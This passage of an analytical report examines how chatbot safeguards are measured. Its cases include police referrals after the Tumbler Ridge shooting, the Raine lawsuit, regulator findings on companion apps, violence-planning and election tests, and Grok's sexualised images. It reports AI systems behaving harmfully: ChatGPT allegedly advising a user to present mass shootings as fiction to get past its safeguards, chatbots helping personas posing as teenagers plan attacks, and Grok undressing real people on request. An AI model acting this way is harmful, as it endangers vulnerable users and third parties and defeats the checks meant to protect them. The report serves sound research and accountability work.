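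OpenAI had also changed its criteria for referring accounts, working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. It no longer expected a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account if the company discovered it today.

The letter dates that work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the killings. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might have referred this one in time. The letter doesn't mention such a check. Any company that lowers its threshold should recheck its old cases, starting with those that narrowly missed the old threshold.

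### What the lawsuits allege

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reports that witnesses filed 30 more in September. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

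The province announced its own suit in California on September 21 (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). It wants OpenAI to pay for the town's recovery, including costs connected with replacing the school. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. By November 19 there were 41 lawsuits.

Much of the dispute concerns what happened between the flag and the ban.

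| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers think? | Two employees saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities | The case did not meet its threshold for telling the police |
| Who decided? | Company leaders did not act on the recommendation | It denies that particular executives took part |
| What happened to the account? | OpenAI deactivated it without permanently blocking her | It banned the account, and she evaded its checks with another |
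| How did ChatGPT affect her? | GPT-4o, the model she used, accepted and reinforced violent thoughts | Conversations with chatbots are protected speech |
| Did OpenAI have to warn anyone? | Yes, as a psychotherapist would | No |

The allegation about the reviewers matters most for anyone designing such a process. If it is true, the software and the reviewers both worked as intended, and the failure came at the last step. But no court has tested the allegation. British Columbia's complaint bases it on *Wall Street Journal* reporting and on whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

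By mid-September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In another motion in November, it argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) explains the argument over the duty to warn. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

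OpenAI is right about the licence, and a therapist also knows a patient far better than a reviewer knows an account. But therapists have this duty because someone who knows of a threat is in a position to prevent it, and that reason could also apply to the reviewers. The free-speech argument may answer the complaint about what ChatGPT wrote, but it has less to do with whether OpenAI's staff should have called the police.

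The public may soon be able to assess more of this case, because on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations on December 8, except those about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the ruling, which describes her as someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources, had reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made "super cute". It had also reported that the chatbot told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If the logs confirm this, the first missed opportunity was the chance to give a safer reply, well before anyone had to consider contacting the police.

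### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but that nobody ended the conversations or told them. They also allege that the system rated the last photograph he sent, on the day he died, as no risk.

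In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before, and that he had broken the terms of use by evading its safeguards. Like the complaint, the answer gives only one side's account.

Even so, the two sides' numbers are compatible, because a chatbot can show a helpline a hundred times to someone who ignores it every time. By then the company has good evidence that the helpline isn't working, and should move to a stronger response. If the alleged flags are right, a crude rule that sent any account with ten self-harm flags in a week to a reviewer would have found him. One person could have read all 377 messages in about 19 hours, at three minutes each. OpenAI introduced its alerts to parents in September 2025, the month after the lawsuit.

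### When a referral may be the mistake

A company can also act too readily. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compares with earlier quarters, or how many conversations it came from.

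As evidence of success, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other described a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities alleged that for two months he had used ChatGPT to talk about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

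His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is serious whether or not he is guilty. A man who writes about killing his son might be responding to a chatbot's request to continue a story, or he might be ignoring its advice to get help. Investigators can't tell which from his messages alone. A referral should include both sides of the exchange and enough of the earlier conversation to show how the subject arose.

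It is too early to call the case a prevented murder or a wrongful arrest. The case also provides little information about the third quarter. If the 54 days ended with his release, the police arrested him around June 20, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter began.

Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about two a day, from a service with more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI's *Trust &amp; transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. American law requires companies to report that material, and a reviewer can often recognise it from the file itself. Assessing a threat requires predicting whether someone will act on it, so a low number of referrals could reflect proper caution, poor detection, or both.

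OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and discuss how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to particular figures. The most useful ones would be the number of cases that reviewers considered for referral, the time from flag to decision, and what the police found in each case six months later. OpenAI should also count the attackers whose accounts it had flagged but not referred. Without that number, a company could report excellent results by referring only the most obvious cases.

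### Whether the threshold should be lower

After Tumbler Ridge, it is natural to want companies to refer more cases to the police. A reviewer sees only what someone typed, but the police may know that the person owns guns or has threatened a neighbour, and even a weak sign from a chatbot conversation could be the information they lack. Banning someone without a referral can even make things worse, because the company can no longer monitor the account and nobody else has been alerted.

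The imminence requirement is also hard to defend when people plan attacks slowly. The killings came eight months after the ban, so the attack was hardly imminent in June 2025, yet that would have been a better time to intervene than February 2026.

The first argument against referring users to the police is that the company would refer some people by mistake. Some would be novelists writing fiction. Others would be mentally ill, and a visit from armed officers during a crisis could end in a death. In a country with a brutal police force, a referral could do more harm than the threat it describes. If users learn that the company may report them to the police for sharing dark thoughts, some will stop telling the chatbot about them, and the company will lose its chance to calm those users down or spot the danger.

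Lower thresholds also produce weaker cases. Suppose 200 referrals include 40 people who would really attack someone. The company lowers its threshold and makes 2,000 referrals, which include 80 such people. It has found 40 more dangerous people, one for every 45 extra referrals. If the police have no more staff, they can give each case only a tenth of the time, and may miss some of the first 40.

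The earlier formula for setting a threshold can make the disagreement more exact. Let λ again be how much worse a miss is than a false referral, and let q be the chance that the police could prevent the attack if they knew. A referral is worthwhile when the probability p of an attack is above

p = 1 / (1 + qλ)

If a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a false referral and the police can always stop it, the company should refer anyone with at least a 0.1% chance of attacking. If the police can stop only one attack in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%. If each false referral also does ten times as much damage, because it leads to weeks in jail rather than a polite visit, the threshold rises to about 9%.

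People who agree about the value of a life can still disagree about referrals because they have different expectations of the police. 정 notes that nobody has shown whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. That uncertainty justifies some caution, but not a threshold so high that a company waits for a named target and a date.

The best change would be to make a false referral less damaging. Through the direct contact that O'Leary promised, Canada and OpenAI could agree on two referral routes, one for emergencies and one for worrying cases without a clear plan. The second would go to a team that includes mental health workers, who could check what the police already know before anyone visits the person. The companion company could then set a lower threshold for referring a case to that team than for making an emergency call. Where no such team exists, or where the police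 are a danger, the company should keep the threshold high.

### Why looking can increase liability

When a company monitors its users, lawyers can later use what it learns against it. The plaintiffs can use OpenAI's monitoring to argue that it knew about Van Rootselaar. A rival that never checked for violence would have no flag to explain, and 정 calls it a paradox that the company that checked may bear more responsibility. A court may also find that a company controlled the risk because it used software and reviewers to pick out dangerous conversations.

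Reporting also carries legal risks. 정 writes that private platforms have no statutory duty under South Korean law to report plans for ordinary violent crime, though a company that doesn't report them risks a negligence claim. If it volunteers a user's conversations to investigators, it risks a privacy claim and may have to prove that the case met a privacy exception for urgent threats to life or health.

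A company shouldn't avoid monitoring conversations to limit its legal risk. Suicidal users and potential victims would be worse off, and ignorance may not be much of a defence, since families can also sue over how a product replied. Companies are also expected, under laws such as Australia's new duty of care, to reduce foreseeable risks, which is hard to do without monitoring. Still, the legal risk gives companies a reason not to monitor, especially a small firm that one lawsuit could bankrupt. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring a basic level of monitoring for every large chatbot, and by protecting companies that make a careful referral in good faith. The protection should also cover a reasoned decision not to refer. Otherwise companies would refer everyone to be safe, and the police would get the 2,000 cases instead of the 200.

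OpenAI's "threshold" is also only its own rule. A conversation that falls below it doesn't prove that the company had no legal duty, as 정 points out, because a court can decide that the rule was too lax. The companion company should write its criteria before it needs them, covering how specific the threat is, whether it has an identifiable target, and how soon the harm could happen. It should name the person who decides, and require a written reason whenever that person rejects a reviewer's recommendation to call the police. Nobody should be able to alter the record afterwards, so that an honest company can use it to defend itself and any carelessness can be detected.

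## What outside tests of released products have found

Outsiders can't read a company's internal record of its decisions unless a court orders its release, but anyone can open an account and test the product. Campaign groups, researchers and voting organisations have tested most of the popular chatbots this way.

### How a product test works

A tester starts by inventing users and giving each a real account with the right age, settings and history, because a product may treat accounts differently. In the October test of ChatGPT's teenage version, only long-running accounts triggered parent alerts. A tester using only those accounts would have missed the failure on new ones.

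The tester can then write a fixed script, which makes comparisons fair because every product gets the same messages. But the conversation stops making sense when the chatbot asks a question that the script doesn't answer. Having a person or a language model improvise the user's side is more realistic, but it makes runs harder to compare. A reasonable compromise is to script the important messages, such as the disclosure of a suicide plan, and improvise the rest.

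Each script needs several runs because chatbots' answers vary. A single run will usually miss even a dangerous reply that comes up one time in five.

Graders score the replies, preferably against a standard that they wrote before seeing any. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on American voting questions, using full answers compiled beforehand from official sources. A language model compared the chatbots' replies with these answers, and seven analysts then scored the replies. A model scored another 600 replies, to leading questions about election controversies, and people checked 5% of them, or 30 replies. They judged the model 92% to 100% accurate, but with so small a sample, its true error rate could be as high as 10% even if it had scored all 30 correctly.

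Finally, the tester can repeat the whole test on a new version of the product. If the failure rate falls from 25% to 20%, the tester needs about 1,100 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With only 100 replies from each, a five-point change could easily be luck. Using the same prompts for both versions helps because it rules out easier prompts as the reason for a lower failure rate.

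A filter benchmark such as BELLS-O measures how often a filter detects a harmful message, but not whether the product applied the right rules to the account, what the user saw next, or whether an alert reached a parent. One tester told ChatGPT that she was 13, but her account stayed in adult mode. A perfect filter would not have helped, because the product was using the wrong settings.

A product test rarely shows which component failed, so the company needs its own logs to find the fault. Invented users aren't a random sample of real ones, so a 25% failure rate in a test doesn't mean that a quarter of real conversations go wrong. Most of these tests imitate ordinary users rather than skilled attackers. Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute do imitate attackers, and they have found ways past the safeguards of the systems they tested, though some took much more effort than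 others.

### What four companion apps told a regulator

A regulator can demand information that outside testers cannot get. On October 16, 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children from July to September. eSafety reported their answers in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The regulator ran no technical tests, so the report relies on the companies' own accounts, which makes their admissions more convincing than their claims.

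None of the four products had a robust age check. They relied on app-store ratings, users stating their own age, or both. In a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 8% had used an AI companion, which would be about 200,000 children nationally.

| Company | Other gaps, July to September 2025 | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Did not ban or suspend users whose messages asked for new child abuse material, or report those messages to the American clearing house | Introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat for Australian under-18s, both in early 2026. Began developing a way to detect distress. |
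| Nomi | No dedicated safety staff. Did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm. Did not check messages for self-harm on half its models. | Promised further age checks. Added a standing instruction to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. |
| Chai | Took no action against users it found to be under age. Did not check the outputs of a model that a partner hosted. | Ended free access in Australia by March 8, 2026. Began redirecting some harmful requests and improved its system for user reports. |
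| Chub AI | No dedicated safety staff. Did not look for messages about self-harm or check any model's outputs. | Blocked Australian users from October 1, 2025 |

Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, including 16 moderators, and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5. Nomi had seven employees, so it is unsurprising that none worked on safety full-time. But a small staff doesn't excuse the lack of a helpline, one of the cheapest safeguards a companion app can have.

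eSafety asked four companies how often their detection tools were wrong, and at least two didn't know. Chub AI had no figures, and Nomi once had error rates for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said that its methods didn't produce a single error rate, but that it measured precision and detection rates in other ways.

User reports don't fill that gap. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 reports about self-harm, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. Character.AI has far more users, but the other two counts could also be low because few users filed reports.

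The companies' answers leave some basic facts unclear. According to the regulator, Chai didn't direct users to help when it detected self-harm, but Chai said it passed such messages to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation". An outside tester could probably settle this in an afternoon by sending fifty messages about self-harm and counting the replies that included a helpline. The regulator also gives two conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models whose outputs weren't checked for self-harm, 17% in its text and 83% in its chart.

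eSafety welcomed the companies' changes as "positive developments". Character.AI's is the strongest, because removing chat for minors takes away the hazard as long as the age check works. Chai's subscription will keep out many children, but perhaps not one who can use a parent's app-store account.

Chub AI's withdrawal is harder to attribute to the notices, because its block began fifteen days before the regulator sent them. The regulator links the withdrawal to its discussions with the companies, which may have started earlier. Before the block, Chub AI told Australians who searched for some of the companions that the law restricted the content, and added "Please use a VPN" (software that hides a user's location). Anyone who took that advice could probably get around the block too. The withdrawal also does not protect children in other countries.

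### Testing replies about self-harm

Of the four, eSafety credited only Character.AI with directing users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. For adults, it did this when a message matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm, so it probably missed indirect hints. On accounts for under-18s, a classifier also checked the chatbot's replies, giving the company a second chance to notice the danger.

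A questionnaire can establish that such a list exists, but measuring how often it fails requires a test. The Youth AI Safety Institute's before-and-after test of ChatGPT is a good model because it used accounts registered to minors and linked some of them to parents. It found that crisis help was missing, which OpenAI disputes. A filter's score would not reveal this kind of failure, since ChatGPT could have recognised the danger and still given a poor answer.

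The companion company should pay particular attention to long conversations, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety can weaken as conversations get longer. The company could write 20 scripts in which a user reveals suicidal thoughts, and run each with the disclosure either in the first message or after 100 exchanges of ordinary or romantic conversation. Running each version ten times on adult accounts and ten times on teenage accounts would take 800 conversations.

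Suppose the chatbot leaves out crisis help in 10% of the 400 short conversations and 20% of the 400 long ones. Two badly handled scripts could account for the whole difference, because ten runs of the same script aren't independent evidence. The company should also count how many scripts got worse in the long conversations. If length made no difference, and each script were equally likely to get better or worse, there would be only about a 2% chance of 15 or more of the 20 getting worse.

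Graders should score separate parts of the reply instead of giving it one safety mark. They could record whether the chatbot gave a helpline for the right country, whether the character dropped its role, whether it gave any information about methods, and whether it later resumed flirting. Two clinicians will agree on these questions more easily than on whether a reply was "appropriate". In the Sword Health study, psychologists often disagreed even about where in a conversation the risk began.

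A convincing test can also do harm. Testers who pose as a suicidal teenager may take a reviewer's attention away from a real one, or even cause a police visit. But if outside testers tell the company beforehand which accounts are theirs, the company could give those accounts special treatment. Outside testers can reduce the danger by using few crisis accounts, stopping when an alert arrives, and immediately telling the company that nobody is at risk. An in-house team can do better by warning the reviewers' manager but not the reviewers.

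### Help with planning an attack

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test whether chatbots would help a teenager plan violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots in November and December 2025. They tested 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They first signalled an interest in violence, then asked about places to target and weapons to use.

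About 75% of the chatbots' replies gave some assistance. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. DeepSeek wished the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" after a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76% of its replies.

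In these conversations, the user had already given the chatbot a reason to be suspicious, so it was wrong to provide information that could help an attacker, even if the user could have found it elsewhere. Much of what an attacker might ask for, such as the address of a politician's office, is easy to find, and a company could reasonably argue that its chatbot adds little when it answers a single question with no context.

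Gizmodo found the results alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test used only 18 scenarios, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Replies within one scenario probably resemble each other, and if they are nearly identical, Claude's 76% could be off by about 20 points in either direction. A three-point difference doesn't justify ranking Perplexity below Meta AI, but the gap between either of them and Claude is much too large to dismiss as sampling error.

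In a summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, the campaign group concludes that guardrails exist and that most companies are "choosing not to use them". The differences between chatbots support the first claim, since at least one company had built a product that usually discouraged attackers. But they don't show whether the other companies chose not to act or tried and did it badly.

A chatbot that refused every request would also get a perfect safety score on scenarios like these, so testers should add harmless conversations that resemble the dangerous ones, such as a student researching the history of political assassinations or a hunter choosing a rifle. The results are also a year old, so the same 18 scenarios would be worth running again. OpenAI, for example, has since announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence.

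### Whether the test reached the real product

Questions about voting are much less sensitive than questions about suicide or violence, but tests that use them are easier to check because official sources usually give the right answer. Such tests also led to a dispute in autumn 2026 about whether the testers had used the same product that the public uses.

Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit, commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features before the November midterm elections. The researchers took common questions from Google's search suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could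 have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions contained such errors, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which other companies' software sends messages to the model. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

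Anthropic's objection is serious. A consumer chatbot combines a model with standing instructions, filters and often web search, and the developer interface may leave some of these out. A tester who uses the developer interface could blame Claude for an error that no visitor to the Claude website would see. Testers like the interface because they can send thousands of questions automatically, whereas typing them into a website takes weeks.

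The non-profit answered that it had got comparable results on the website. That was the right check, but its value depends on how many questions were asked. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions through each route and about a third of the answers are wrong. If the two sets of answers are independent, a difference of up to about 13 percentage points could be chance. So the website could be noticeably safer, with 22 errors instead of 33, and the results would still look comparable. Asking the same questions several times through both routes would give a clearer answer.

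Companies and outside testers have disagreed since at least early 2024 about whether tests through developer interfaces reflect what users experience. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models this way. The organisers acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but pointed out that other AI services rely on them. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't mirror what a person would usually experience with a chatbot, Fortune (2024) reported.

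Both sides were partly right, because they were talking about different products. Results from a developer interface are weak evidence about Meta's own chatbot but much better evidence about the homework firm's, because that firm accesses its model through this kind of interface and has to add any missing safeguards itself.

The test by de la Fuente and colleagues shows that differences in how testers access models can also make a ranking unreliable. In June 2026, they tested five of the six models through developer interfaces with web search switched on. Meta offered no comparable access, so analysts typed the questions into its consumer chatbot by hand, using software to appear to be in the relevant state. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary voting questions in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. Meta's Muse Spark came last at 61%, and twice gave the wrong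 date for Election Day. Its lower score may reflect a worse model, the different access method, or both, and de la Fuente and colleagues rightly warn against comparing it directly with the others.

They also asked each question only once in each language, so each model gave 150 English answers. The five-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could therefore be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 64%, was clearly behind both.

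Anthropic ran its own election test, using more than 600 prompts about the midterms to see whether Claude would search the web. Searching matters because a model's training data stops at a certain date, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer. Claude had search available in the June test, and more than a third of its English answers were still incomplete, outdated or wrong. The homework firm should likewise check whether a student in distress got useful help, not only whether the crisis filter switched on.

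Comparisons within one product are less affected by the route used to reach it. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked the same questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55% across the six models, and every model did worse. Each model received both languages through the same route, so the route alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Gardner also reports that the products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

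For the same reason, a buyer can trust a test that compares a product with its own earlier version, or short conversations with long ones, more than a ranking of rival chatbots. In either case, the tester should publish how they accessed the product, the date, the model version and the account settings. Without these details, a company can dismiss a bad result as a fault in the test, and nobody else can repeat the test to check.

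## Whether fewer people are harmed

A company can pass all its tests after every update and still not know whether its safeguards have protected anyone from harm. That also depends on what users do after they read a reply, which the company rarely finds out.

### Four levels of evidence

The table ranks the evidence, starting with the kind that says least about injuries.

| Level | What it measures | Why success may not carry to the next level |
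|---|---|---|
| Filter accuracy | How many labelled messages a filter gets right | The filter may not run on the account, or the chatbot may answer badly despite a flag |
| Product behaviour | What happens to test accounts | Real users write differently and stay for months |
| Harmful exchanges in real traffic | How often real users get a harmful reply or image | Users may ignore a good reply, or go elsewhere for a bad one |
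| Injuries | Deaths, self-harm, abuse and other damage to people | |

A gain at one level usually produces a smaller gain at the next. In a hypothetical case, a filter catches 95% of messages from suicidal users and runs on 80% of their accounts. The chatbot replies well to 90% of flagged messages, and one in ten users who get a good reply does something safer because of it. The safeguard then helps 6.8% of the users in danger (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.10). Improving the filter to 99% would raise that to only 7.1%. Getting two in ten users to act on a good reply would double the original figure to 13.7%, but filter benchmarks don't measure how often users act on replies.

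The ranking is by relevance, not quality. A careful count of bad replies can be more informative than a few stories about terrible injuries, because nobody knows how common such injuries are.

### OpenAI's figures on mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures from real traffic. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It estimated that undesired replies in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%, counting a reply as undesired if it didn't fully comply with OpenAI's own written guides to good and bad answers.

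OpenAI measured the change in three ways. The percentages in the third column come from its published compliance rates.

| Subject | Fall in real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall on hard test conversations, graded by software, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Fall on hard conversations, graded by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) | 39% |
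| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

Undesired replies fell in every cell, which is decent evidence that ChatGPT improved by OpenAI's standards. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on how it is measured. For psychosis and mania, the gain was noticeably smaller in real traffic than on the software-graded test, as we would expect if success at the second level carries over only partly to the third.

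The clinicians saw the smallest improvement, even though they compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that the original GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further fall of 65% would put the new model about 74% below GPT-4o, but the clinicians' figure for psychosis and mania was 39%. Both figures could be right, because the clinicians graded deliberately difficult conversations. They also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say who or what graded the real traffic, so its headline figure is the hardest to check.

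OpenAI gave no starting rate for real traffic either. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. A 65% fall in bad replies would be a large improvement, but thousands of these people would still get one every week. If 10% of them had been getting a bad reply, the number would fall from 120,000 to 42,000. If the starting rate was 2%, it would fall from 24,000 to 8,400.

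These estimates also depend on finding the sensitive conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that its system misses some and wrongly includes others. If it doesn't detect that the woman asking who might take her dog is in danger, her conversation probably won't be in the sample, and a cheerful reply to her won't count as a failure. The fall could therefore be smaller among users whose distress is hardest to detect.

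Later updates have not filled these gaps. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described "encouraging engagement" with parental controls, which refers to use rather than benefit. The company's later figures on safety summaries came from tests and again lacked starting rates. OpenAI has warned that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its methods keep changing. It could reduce that problem by regrading a fixed set of old conversations each time it changes the method.

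### What happened when X limited Grok

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they could observe Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Users can ask Grok's public account to alter a photo in an open thread. In late December 2025, they began asking it to undress women and children in photos. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

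In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok in nine days, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that about 65% of the images were sexualised and that more than 23,000 images showed children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

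In this case, harmful output is almost the same thing as injury, because publishing such a picture itself harms the person in it.

On January 8, 2026, X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it announced that it had blocked all users from using that account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to DW, X also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

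Three other groups measured what Grok did around the time of these limits or after them. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated an earlier count of images on X. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters reporters asked the Grok chatbot to sexualise photos of themselves and one another. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled public conversations in which Grok had made an image.

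| Dates | Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 25 to January 1 | AI Forensics | Share of public images showing people in minimal attire | About half |
| January 13 to 14 | AI Forensics | The same | Below 10% |
| January 14 to 16 | Reuters | Requests for sexualised images that succeeded | 45 of 55 |
| January 27 to 28 | Reuters | The same | 29 of 43 |
| February 19 to March 27 | Fontana and colleagues | Share of public image conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person on request | About 3% |

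The two counts by AI Forensics are the best before-and-after evidence, because the same group measured the same thing. They show a fall of at least four-fifths. But the second count ended on January 14, the day X announced its block on revealing edits, so the block can't explain much of the fall unless X had introduced it earlier. The paywall may have driven away people who were making such edits for fun. The craze may also have been fading, and several governments had started investigations.

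There is better evidence that the block itself had some effect. Conger and colleagues report that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A fading craze would reduce the number of requests, but it wouldn't make Grok's response depend on the garment requested.

The final 3% isn't comparable with the earlier 41% or 65%, so it doesn't show that abuse fell by more than 90%. The earlier figures are shares of images and cover sexualised pictures in general. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, and only those in which someone explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got it. They had no data from before the limits and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. They did find that it continued, with 1,526 confirmed cases in their sample of about 50,000 image conversations.

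They also found that 170 repeat requesters were responsible for 56% of the confirmed cases, and nine accounts were responsible for a fifth. Suspending an account after its second confirmed case would therefore have prevented many later cases, unless the users had opened new accounts.

The limits didn't extend to Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics found that these could produce far more explicit images than the account on X, including full nudity. In *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais (2026) reports that a think tank's mid-January analysis found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-generated content. Reuters' prompts succeeded 82% of the time in its first round and 67% in its second, but with so few prompts the difference could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

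X could answer much of the remaining question about cause. Because it blocked some images only in certain countries, it could compare the change in those countries with the change elsewhere. Outsiders would struggle to make this comparison without X's help. Fontana and colleagues asked X for research data under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2025, and X refused.

### Why a rising count can be good news

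Companies publish far more numbers about CSAM than about most other harms, because US law requires them to report it. OpenAI made 126,597 CSAM reports in the first half of 2026. A higher number in the next half-year could mean that more people are uploading abuse images, that OpenAI is detecting a larger share of those images, or both.

The number of reports is roughly the number of abusive items multiplied by the share that the company detects. If users upload 1,000 abusive images one year and the company finds 30%, it makes 300 reports. If they upload 800 the next year and it finds 60%, it makes 480. Reports have risen by 60% although abuse has fallen by 20%. A drop in reports can be equally misleading, because reports also fall suddenly when a detector breaks.

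The reports also mix different events. A company's child-safety figures can include old photographs that users upload, new images that a model generates, written requests that the model refuses, and files in a training dataset. Finding abuse images in a training dataset is useful, but it is not evidence of what the company's users are doing.

A company could make its counts more informative by separating these categories, dividing by the number of users, and noting when it changed its detection tools. It could also run last year's detector alongside the new one for a few months. If the old detector's count stays flat while the new one's rises, the increase probably comes from better detection.

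Comparing the results of two detectors can also help estimate how many abusive images both miss. If hash matching finds 300 abusive images, a classifier finds 400, and 200 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 300 × 400 / 200, or 600. The two tools have found 500 different images between them, so about 100 remain undetected. This assumes that being caught by one tool doesn't make an image more likely to be caught by the other. In practice, both tools tend to catch the easy cases, which makes 600 an underestimate.

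Totals of banned accounts and police referrals have the same ambiguity.

### The missing trials

The best way to separate a safeguard's effect from other influences is to switch it on for a random group of users and compare them with the rest. A company can also introduce it to randomly chosen groups at different times. Very few published trials of this kind, if any, follow what happens to chatbot users.

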